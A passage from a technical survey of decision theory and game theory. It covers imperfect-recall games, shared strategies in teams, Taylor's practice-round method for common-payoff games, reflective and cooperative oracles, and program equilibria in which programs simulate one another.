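Always continuing is clearly better than always exiting, and an agent could compare the two directly. In larger problems, the best policy may be too hard to find. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that a forgetful agent's expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities its policy assigns, like 1 − p + 2p². The policies consistent with CDT and thirding are the points that satisfy the standard first-order conditions for a maximum. An agent can search for such points by repeatedly adjusting its policy in a direction that raises the expected payoff.

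Finding the global maximum is NP-hard, even when the agent always sees the same observation and no path has more than three steps. So no efficient method exists unless a large class of problems believed to be hard are all easy. Tewolde and colleagues derive one of their hardness results from the problem of finding the best joint plan in a common-payoff game. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) reports that policies consistent with CDT remain relatively easy to find in games with several forgetful players, and raises the question of whether CDT suits agents with limited computing power.

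### Teams that share one strategy

Designers often give every member of a team the same policy, which makes the team resemble the absent-minded driver. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) study common-payoff games in which interchangeable players must use the same strategy. They prove that if no small change to the shared strategy would help, then no player can gain by changing strategy alone, however large the change.

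Their proof resembles Taylor's. If one player could gain by switching to some action, all the interchangeable players could shift a tiny probability towards it. When this shift changes anyone's action, it nearly always changes exactly one player's, which helps on average. So a small change could improve the shared strategy, which contradicts the assumption that none could.

In one of their examples, two self-driving taxis must each choose between a group that wants to go home and a group that wants to go to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they go to the same one. If both use the same strategy, they do best by each tossing a fair coin, as in the XOR game, for an average payoff of 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, because its partner is equally likely to choose either group.

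This arrangement is fragile if both taxis can change. If one becomes slightly more likely to choose the home group, the other does better by always choosing work, and the first should then always choose home. Emmons and colleagues prove that, outside certain degenerate games, a locally best shared strategy withstands small joint changes exactly when it involves no randomising.

A game with ten robots illustrates a stable case. The team gets 1 if every robot chooses action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b while the other nine choose c. If the robots all use the same strategy and aim for the second outcome, they succeed at most 38.7% of the time, by each choosing b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise. They do better by all choosing a, and no small change to their strategies would improve on this, even if the change were different for each robot.

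The theorem implies that a local optimum is an equilibrium, but not that it is a good one. In the high/low game, two players who each choose high with probability p expect a payoff of 10p² + 5(1 − p)², and both choosing low is a local optimum. If the players start at a random p and keep changing it in small steps that raise this payoff, they end at low whenever p starts below 1/3. Restarting several times solves the problem here, because ten random starts would all lead to low only about once in 59,000 attempts.

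Emmons and colleagues found that restarts also help in larger games. They generated 100 games of each size, with two to five players and two to five actions, and searched each game 20 times for the best shared strategy. They could not be sure of the true optimum, so they compared each search with the best result they had found. A single search matched that result up to 93% of the time in small games with random payoffs, but as little as 24% of the time in larger ones and in games that reward matching. The best of ten searches matched it at least 87% of the time.

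The best shared strategy involved randomising in 36% to 60% of the games with random payoffs, depending on the size of the game, so in those games it was unstable in the same way as the taxis' coin tosses. It never involved randomising in the games that reward matching.

### Teams that can't get stuck

In some teams, individually best choices lead to the group's best. Roy Radner proved a general result of this kind in 1962. As *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* (2016) presents it, each member of a team has separate information and chooses one or more real numbers, and the team wants to minimise a common cost. If the cost is smooth and convex in the members' choices, then under some technical conditions a plan that satisfies each member's own condition for an optimum is also best for the team. A cost is convex if its value halfway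 between any two joint choices is never more than the average of its values at those two choices. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) notes that one of Radner's technical conditions rules out some applications, and that Krainak and others later relaxed it.

For example, suppose two players choose numbers x and y, want both to be 1, and also want them to be close together. Their cost is

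(x − y)² + (x − 1)² + (y − 1)².

If both start at 0, the first player does best by moving to 1/2. The second then moves to 3/4, the first to 7/8, and so on, so they approach 1 without coordinating.

If the penalty for differing is 2|x − y| instead of (x − y)², the cost is still convex but no longer smooth, so the players can reach a point where neither can lower the cost alone, even though they could lower it together. At x = y = 0, the cost is 2. If the first player moves to any other x, the cost rises by at least x², and the same is true for the second player and y. If both move to 1, the cost falls to zero.

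The high/low game fails the other condition, which is that the expected payoff must be concave, the counterpart of convexity for a quantity the players want to maximise. Halfway between "both low" and "both high", each player tosses a private coin, and they average 3.75. If the payoff were concave, they would average at least 7.5, which is their average with a shared coin.

Taylor's problem with noisy readings is also harmless when the cost is smooth and the players can choose any number. Suppose the target is u instead of 1, and each player chooses their own reading of u. Both choices are within ε of u and within 2ε of each other, so the cost is at most 6ε². Small disagreements cause small losses because the players don't have to choose between two distant options.

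### Practice rounds

Players with a few separate options need another way out. In August 2018, a month after her result on Buridan's ass, Taylor showed that they can escape poor equilibria by practising. Her method works for any common-payoff game with finitely many actions. In the first practice round, everyone chooses an action at random. In each later round:

1. A shared random number picks one player, with equal chances for all. The others repeat their last action.
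2. The chosen player looks at the payoff U from the previous round. With probability exp(α·(u_min − U)), this player draws a new action at random, which may turn out to be the old one. Otherwise they also repeat their last action.

u_min is the lowest possible payoff, and α is a positive number the players agree on in advance. A player who has just received u_min always redraws, and higher payoffs make a redraw less likely. Only the last practice round counts.

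Players following these rules eventually choose each joint action with a probability proportional to exp(α·U), even though none of them plans for the group and the chosen player doesn't work out which action would be better. Taylor's earlier method for games with many joint actions uses the same kind of weights, but here nobody has to calculate them.

To see why, suppose there are n players with k actions each, and let a and b be joint actions that differ only in one player's action. To move from a to b, the shared number must pick that player, the player must redraw, and the draw must give the right action. The probability of this is

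exp(α·(u_min − U(a))) / (nk).

Now suppose the players are at each joint action a with probability exp(α·U(a))/Z, where Z is the sum of these weights over all joint actions. The probability that they are at a and then move to b is

exp(α·U(a))/Z × exp(α·(u_min − U(a)))/(nk) = exp(α·u_min)/(nkZ).

U(a) cancels out, so a move from b to a is as likely as a move from a to b. This holds for every pair of joint actions, a property called detailed balance, so the probabilities stay the same from one round to the next. The players can reach any joint action from any other by changing one action at a time, and they can always stay where they are. By a standard theorem, their probabilities therefore approach these values from any starting point.

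A larger α concentrates the probability on the best joint actions. Let u* be the highest payoff and u′ the second highest. For a long-run loss of at most L, Taylor sets

α = (n·log k + log((u* − u_min)/L)) / (u* − u′).

This makes each inferior joint action less likely than a best one by a factor of at least kⁿ(u* − u_min)/L. There are fewer than kⁿ inferior joint actions, so their total probability is at most L/(u* − u_min), and each is worse than a best one by at most u* − u_min.

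The shared number ensures that only one player changes at a time, which the proof requires. The players' common history also links their choices in the final round, so Taylor's proof that independent choices fail near a tie doesn't apply. If X and Y are both worth 1 in her earlier game and α is 5, the players eventually mismatch only about 0.7% of the time.

### How long the high/low game takes

In the high/low game with α = 1, the weights are e¹⁰ for both high, e⁵ for both low, and 1 for each of the two mismatches, so in the long run both players choose high about 99.3% of the time.

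The players may take a while to reach "both high". When both are playing low, the player selected that round redraws with probability e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, and half of these redraws give low again. They therefore take about 300 rounds on average to leave "both low". They then mismatch and earn nothing, so the next player selected always redraws, which is equally likely to take them to "both high" or back to "both low". They favour "both high" in the long run only because they are 148 times less likely to leave it in any given round than to leave "both low".

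The following figures come from working through these rules for three values of α, with a random first round:

| α | Both high in the long run | Average rounds to leave both low | Average rounds from both low to both high | Both high after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91.3% | 24 | 53 | 91% |
| 1 | 99.3% | 297 | 598 | 90% |
| 2 | 99.995% | 44,053 | 88,110 | 51% |

Raising α improves the final result but delays it. With α = 2, the players take about 44,000 rounds on average to leave "both low", and after 1,000 rounds their chance of both choosing high is hardly higher than after the first few. Taylor's formula for a loss of at most 0.01 gives α ≈ 1.66, and with that value the players take 8,000 rounds on average to leave "both low".

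One reader objected that such rare exploration would make the method hard to use. Taylor agreed that related methods are much more efficient in practice. But she replied that she wanted to solve a theoretical problem, even if the solution took exponential time.

### Log-linear learning

Taylor's method resembles log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume described in 1993. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) describes the same process under the name logit dynamics. In both methods, one randomly chosen player updates at each step. But in log-linear learning, the player compares all their actions, assuming the others will repeat theirs, and picks each with probability proportional to exp(β·payoff), where β plays the role of α.

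In a common-payoff game, this leads to the same long-run probabilities, proportional to exp(β·U), so the players choose the best joint action almost all the time if β is large. The result also covers potential games, where players can have different payoffs as long as a single function, the potential, tracks what each gains or loses by switching alone. In these games, log-linear learning favours the joint action with the highest potential.

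The main difference is that a log-linear learner has to work out what each alternative would have earned, whereas Taylor's player needs only the payoff the group received. This knowledge saves some time, because log-linear learners don't waste redraws on the action they already have. With β = 1, they leave "both low" in the high/low game after about 149 rounds on average, half as many as with Taylor's method, but with β = 2 they still need about 22,000. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) bounds how long log-linear learning takes to get close to the best equilibrium in potential games generally.

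### One-shot games and conflicting interests

Both methods need many rounds, so players who meet only once can't use them directly. Taylor suggests that simulated games could replace the practice rounds. These would be a series of similar one-shot games between agents with more and more computing power, each able to simulate the earlier games. The players in the last game would then share a history without having met, but would need enough computing power to reconstruct it.

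The method also depends on a common goal, or something close to one. Taylor expects the proof to work for players who rank all the outcomes in the same order but value them differently. One commenter raised a harder case in which three people vote on which of them to sacrifice, and all die if the vote is tied. Any two can save themselves by voting for the third, so there are three possible alliances and no outcome that is best for everyone.

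The method fails in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player decides whether to redraw based on their own payoff, and the payoffs are those in Aumann's example: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 6 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. In that last case, the cooperator always redraws if chosen, because 0 is the lowest payoff, while the defector almost never does. The players therefore move from there to mutual defection far more often than to mutual cooperation. With α = 2, they both defect about 79% of the time in the long run and both cooperate in only about one round in 28,000. A larger α brings players with a common goal closer to their best outcome, but here it makes mutual defection even more common.

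## What the results demand of a formal decision theory

Taylor's practice rounds were part of a larger project. In *Buridan’s ass in coordination games*, she had proposed to build a formal decision theory in three steps:

1. Solve common-payoff problems in which players reason about each other using something like a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it.
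2. Extend the solution to players with different payoffs.
3. Extend it again to agents who are part of the world they act in and are uncertain about logic, for example about the result of a calculation they haven't finished.

In July 2018, she considered even the first step unsolved. A month later, she thought her practice rounds came close to solving it by replacing the oracle. But the method can't be extended to the second step, because it leads to mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma. She concluded that the first step needs a different solution, unless someone can solve games with different payoffs directly. Her method also makes players "sticky", since they mostly repeat their last action, and this is hard to derive from an agent's beliefs about the others.

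### How a reflective oracle works

Two programs that try to predict each other by simulation never finish, because each simulates the other simulating it. Unlimited computing power doesn't solve the problem. Suppose one player wins if two pennies match and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic and predict each other correctly, the second will choose the opposite of whatever the first chooses, and the first will then want to switch.

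*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids both difficulties with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. Each question to the oracle is whether a given program returns 1 with probability greater than a given probability p. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, with any odds.

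A program can query an oracle about whether the program itself returns 1 more than half the time, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. An oracle that always gives the same answer to this question would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, so both answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle satisfies the rule for all such questions at once.

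A CDT agent can use this oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent describes a program E that returns 1 with probability

1/2 + (expected payoff of action 1 − expected payoff of action 0)/2.

The agent asks whether E returns 1 more than half the time, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. The payoffs may depend on other agents who ask similar questions, but no agent gets stuck in a loop, because each asks only one question.

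In the high/low game, let action 1 be high. If the partner chooses high with probability p, E returns 1 with probability 0.25 + 0.75p. Three kinds of oracle are then consistent:

- If both players always choose high, E always returns 1, and yes is the right answer.
- If both always choose low, E returns 1 a quarter of the time, and no is right.
- If each chooses high with probability 1/3, E returns 1 exactly half the time, so the oracle may say yes with probability 1/3.

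These are the game's three Nash equilibria. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that CDT agents using a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. The agents' reasoning does not favour the better equilibria.

The oracle also draws each answer independently, even when two agents ask the same question. Agents who share an oracle therefore share expectations about each other, but they don't share a random number.

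### Equilibria that change continuously

Because the answers are independent, Claim 1 applies to agents whose choices vary continuously with the payoffs. In Taylor's game, these agents lose at least 0.5 at some value of u.

They do even worse if they must also play a Nash equilibrium at every u. Suppose both know u exactly. For any u above 0, the game has three equilibria: both choose X, both choose Y, or each chooses Y with probability 1/(1 + u). These form three separate curves when plotted against u, so a continuous rule for picking an equilibrium must stay on one. Always choosing X loses 1 when u is 2, and always choosing Y loses nearly 1 when u is close to 0. The mixture earns only 2/3 when u is 2, a loss of 1⅓. To avoid a loss of at least 1, the players must jump from one curve to another.

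Taylor wanted continuity for two reasons. When an agent reasons about how changing its policy would change the equilibrium, the standard proofs that a consistent answer exists require the equilibrium to respond continuously, or nearly so. She also expected jumps to make it harder to derive the group's best result from individually best choices, because a "valley of bad policies" lies between decent policies and good ones. In the high/low game, for example, if both players gradually raise their probability of choosing high from 0 to 1, their average payoff falls from 5 to 3⅓ before rising to 10.

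### A correlated oracle

Taylor also devised an oracle that can link agents' choices. It determines the answers to all questions in a single random draw, so the answers can depend on each other. Each question asks which of several options has the highest expected value. For the oracle to be valid, any option it might name must have the highest expected value given that the oracle named it.

This is the obedience condition that defines correlated equilibrium. When CDT agents use such oracles to play a game, the valid oracles correspond exactly to the game's correlated equilibria.

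The valid oracles form a convex set, which means any mixture of two of them is also valid. Suppose a hidden coin flip determines which of two valid oracles is used, and an agent hears "X". The agent's situation is a weighted average of two situations in which X is best, so X is best on average too. Ordinary reflective oracles don't have this property. For example, take a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself returns 1 more than half the time, and returns 1 if the answer is yes. It can consistently return 1 with probability 0, 1/2 or 1, but not with probability 1/4.

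Taylor proves that the valid oracles vary with the game as a Kakutani map. Such a map assigns a set of solutions to each game, and it satisfies three conditions:

- Every game has at least one solution.
- The solutions to each game form a convex set.
- If a series of games approaches some limit, and solutions to those games also approach a limit, the second limit is a solution to the first.

Nash equilibria meet the first and third conditions but not the second. Shizuo Kakutani proved that if a map of this kind assigns to each point of a closed, bounded, convex set a subset of that set, some point belongs to the subset assigned to it. This result could allow agents to reason consistently about how their own policies affect the equilibrium they play.

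Correlation also removes the conflict between continuity and good play in Taylor's game. When both players know u, it is a correlated equilibrium for them to choose Y together with any probability and X together otherwise. They can let the probability of Y rise linearly from 0 at u = 1 − w to 1 at u = 1 + w. They then never mismatch, and they lose at most w/8 by sometimes choosing the worse option together, a loss they can make as small as they like by reducing w.

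However, the correlated oracle permits this behaviour but does not require it. Independent answers can also satisfy its condition, and Taylor's proof that a valid oracle exists constructs one with independent answers. When u is 1, players who toss separate coins still satisfy the condition but lose half a unit. In the high/low game, the worst correlated equilibrium is the private mixture that yields 3⅓, so a correlated oracle guarantees no more than an ordinary one. Taylor therefore doubted that correlated oracles alone could complete her first step.

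### An oracle for evidential agents

Taylor tried a related idea for agents who follow evidential decision theory. These agents compare the payoffs they expect given each action, but the expected payoff is undefined for an action they are certain not to take. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and is certain it will take the $5. Any estimate of the payoff from taking the $10 is then consistent with its beliefs, including one low enough to make it take the $5.

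She solves this by accepting an oracle only if it is a limit of approximate oracles that give every answer some chance of occurring. Under each approximation, the agent sometimes takes the $10 and can see that doing so is better, so it also takes the $10 in the limit.

Taylor later noticed that this fails for some teams. Suppose one agent can end the game with a payoff of 0 or pass control to a second agent, who chooses between payoffs of 1/2 and 1. Both want the highest payoff. Under one valid oracle, the first agent passes and the second takes 1/2. In the approximations, the second agent rarely takes 1, but when it does, the first ends the game at least half the time, so taking 1 looks no better than taking 1/2. In the limit, the first agent never ends the game, yet the possibility that it could still affects the second agent's choice. She considered this a serious problem for common-payoff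 games with several players.

### Cooperative oracles

Another approach is to build the selection into the oracle. A cooperative oracle is a reflective oracle chosen to be Pareto-optimal, meaning no other consistent oracle would make some player better off without making another worse off. In the high/low game, CDT agents with a cooperative oracle both choose high.

The definition needs adjusting because one oracle serves every game in the world. Suppose a jailer wants two prisoners to serve long sentences but has no influence on their choices. Any change that helps the prisoners hurts the jailer, so every outcome is Pareto-optimal. The adjusted definition ignores harm to spectators like the jailer. A change counts as an improvement for a player if it benefits them, doesn't hurt anyone whose choices affect their payoff, and doesn't affect players in unrelated games. An oracle that is optimal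 in this sense exists for every finite group of players whose policies and payoffs depend only on each other.

The outcome a cooperative oracle can achieve depends on the players' policies. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma each match the other's probability of cooperating, every probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and the oracle selects full cooperation. If one of them aims to cooperate slightly less often than the other, only mutual defection is consistent. Two CDT agents also defect, because defecting is each agent's best response whatever the other does.

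It remains unclear which policy players should use. Copying the other player's probability of cooperating protects a player from exploitation, but it means cooperating with someone who would cooperate regardless. The designers of cooperative oracles wanted a policy that would defect in that case.

Bargaining raises a further difficulty. Suppose A proposes how to split $100 and B can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. B can reject unfair offers just often enough that A gains nothing by making them. For example, if B considers an even split fair and A offers $40, B might reject the offer one time in six. A then expects $50, the same as from an even split, and B expects $33.33. This works even if A considers a 60/40 split fair. But B must already have some idea of a fair split, which the oracle doesn't provide.

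In Taylor's game, a cooperative oracle would make players who know u jump from X to Y at u = 1. If they instead have noisy readings of u, their answers are still independent given u, so they lose at least 0.5 at some value of u.

### Programs that simulate each other

In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' code and then chooses an action for that player. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither would gain by submitting anything else. But mutual cooperation fails if the two copies differ by a single character.

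Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe a more robust program that Oesterheld had devised. It cooperates outright 1% of the time. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its action. Two such programs simulate each other to an average depth of 99 before one cooperates outright, and then each program above it copies that cooperation.

The method doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program simulates both of the others 99% of the time, the simulations multiply faster than they end, and the programs finish only about 1% of the time. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this problem with a shared list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below a small ε, and treats this count as the number of earlier rounds in an imaginary repeated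 game. It then simulates every program with numbers removed from the start of the list, so the simulated programs are all in earlier rounds. The programs halt, and all see the same history.

With the shared list, the programs can sustain any average payoffs that the players could achieve by correlating their actions, provided each player gets more than the others could limit them to. Without the list, they can't sustain some of these payoffs. Cooper and colleagues show this with three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects can get 14, while those who cooperate get nothing. But if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.

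With shared randomness, two pirates can threaten to hire lawyers together if the third defects, so full cooperation is stable. Without it, pirate 1 can submit a program that defects three times in four. Each of the others runs simulations on their own random numbers and therefore detects the defection with probability 3/4, independently of the other. If they respond with lawyers, both hire one only nine times in sixteen, and pirate 1 averages

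(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × (3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10) = 10.75.

If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 still averages 10.66. Both figures are higher than the 10 from cooperating. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, a broad class of programs that learn about each other only by simulation cannot sustain full cooperation here, provided the programs don't punish by not halting.

Shared randomness isn't needed if each punishment works separately. In another of the paper's games, a player who defects with probability q gains 5q, and each of the other two can take away 3. Each detects the defection with probability close to q, so together they reduce the defector's payoff by nearly 6q on average, whether or not they punish on the same occasions.

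Extra simulations can also remove the incentive to be greedy. Suppose Alice can keep $3 or send it to Bob, who receives double. Bob can then be greedy and keep all $6, or be fair, keeping $2 and returning $4. If Alice sends the money only when one simulation of Bob is fair, Bob can be greedy with probability q and average (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars, which reaches $2.25 when q is 1/4. If she requires two independent simulations to be fair, he averages (1 − q)²(2 + 4q) dollars, which is never more than the $2 he gets by always being fair.

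These results describe what players can sustain but don't predict what they will choose. In the high/low game, programs with a shared list can sustain any average payoff above 3⅓, up to 10. Conitzer and Oesterheld also point out that program games don't address how an agent itself should reason. The people who submit the programs do the strategic thinking, so the results don't supply the theory Taylor wanted for her second step.

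### Agents who learn about each other

The agents in the 2015 work on reflective oracles can ask the oracle about each other's programs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to learn how the others behave.

The results address a problem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised in 1993. Players who start with a prior over each other's strategies learn to predict each other if their priors give some probability to what the others actually do. But each player's best strategy depends on their prior, so the set of strategies they consider has to include the best responses to beliefs about that same set. A small example for the repeated prisoner's dilemma is the set of strategies that cooperate until a given round or until anyone defects, and defect from then on. The best response to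 someone who will probably start defecting in round 10 is to start in round 9, and that strategy is also in the set.

It took 22 years to find a rich set with this property. Wyeth and colleagues use all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can carry out. This set includes every ordinary computable strategy and best responses to suitable beliefs about the set. They prove that players with such beliefs come to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium in any known, infinitely repeated game with computable payoffs. Players who don't know the game also approach equilibrium play if they repeatedly pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and act as if it were true.

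The strategies depend on an oracle but are limit-computable, so an ordinary program can approximate them ever more closely, though it can never determine how close it is. But the theorems guarantee only a Nash equilibrium, and two players who always choose low are in one. The players must also share an oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge.

Players who see each other's past moves could use one player's random moves as shared randomness, but the theorems don't imply that they will.

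*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes up part of Taylor's third step. It describes agents that predict a universe they are part of, which may contain other agents using the same prediction method. A new kind of reflective oracle makes this consistent, and the paper contains a proof that one exists. But an oracle answers hard questions immediately, whereas an agent that is uncertain about logic has to act before it has worked out the answers.

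### From one game to a constraint on theories

Taylor's inference from Claim 1 is valid but limited. It rules out a guarantee for any theory that always leads to independent choices, both in her game and in any larger class of problems that includes it.

The game only requires the players to share information. The information need not be random, since a shared faulty reading would also work. Whether they share a reading or a random number depends on their situation, and a decision theory can only specify how to use what they have.

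Following a decision theory can also lead players to waste the shared random number. Suppose two CDT players consider all values of u equally likely, and both start with Taylor's random cut-off, which they see is 0.96, with ε at 0.01. A player whose reading is exactly 0.96 thinks the partner is equally likely to be above or below the cut-off, so choosing Y is worth about 0.48 and choosing X is worth 0.5. The player therefore does better with a cut-off about 0.0002 higher, and the partner can then gain by moving slightly higher too. If they keep adjusting, their cut-offs end up very close to 1 whatever R was, and the random number no longer benefits them.

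A planner who chose both policies together under the same prior wouldn't want the random cut-off either, because a fixed cut-off at 1 does slightly better on average. The same is true of version 1.1 of updateless decision theory, which solves the high/low game and Wei Dai's problem of the numbered copies. Agents with reflective oracles also maximise an average, since Fallenstein and colleagues give each agent a probability distribution over possible worlds. Lacking a shared number doesn't make any of these agents fail in Taylor's game by their own standard.

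A decision theory that aims to guarantee coordination must evaluate the players' policies jointly, let those policies depend on a shared signal, and let the players keep following the signal after they see it. Causal decision theory (CDT) doesn't meet these conditions, even when the players share a random number.

The pirates are better evidence that shared randomness matters to agents who maximise an average. They know all the payoffs and don't care about worst cases, yet they can't sustain full cooperation by simulation alone. But pirates whose programs check that the others' code is identical to their own can cooperate without shared randomness.

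### Ways around the result

Players can also avoid Taylor's conclusion by giving up one of her assumptions. With ε at 0.01, the options compare as follows:

| Approach | Loss | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting a prior | 0.0033 on average if u is uniform from 0 to 2 | A prior that is right about how common near-ties are |
| Switching abruptly at u = 1 | None | Exact knowledge of u |
| Sending one message | At most 0.00125 | A channel that works after the players get their readings |
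| Accepting losses near ties | None, unless u is within 0.01 of 1, where it reaches 0.50 | Tolerance for occasional large losses |
| Sharing a random number | At most 0.042 with the best range of cut-offs | A number that doesn't influence u |

A prior is the cheapest solution for players who already have one they trust.

Abrupt policies help only if the players' readings are identical, and they may be physically impossible to carry out on time. Lamport mentions a psychology paper on how long people take to choose between two options. Its formula implied that this time grows without limit as the options become equal, but its plotted curve stayed finite. Abrupt policies also rule out proofs that rely on continuity.

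Communication works better than shared randomness. One player can decide alone and send the other a single bit, so that they always match and lose no more than a single player would. Even if the message gets lost one time in a hundred and the receiver then follows their own reading, the worst loss stays below 0.007. But players who can send messages after getting their readings no longer face the original problem, which was to choose separately.

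Accepting losses near ties means adopting the weaker guarantee that the players do well at every u outside a narrow band. This may be enough for many purposes, but the players can't claim that near-ties are rare without knowing something about how u arises.
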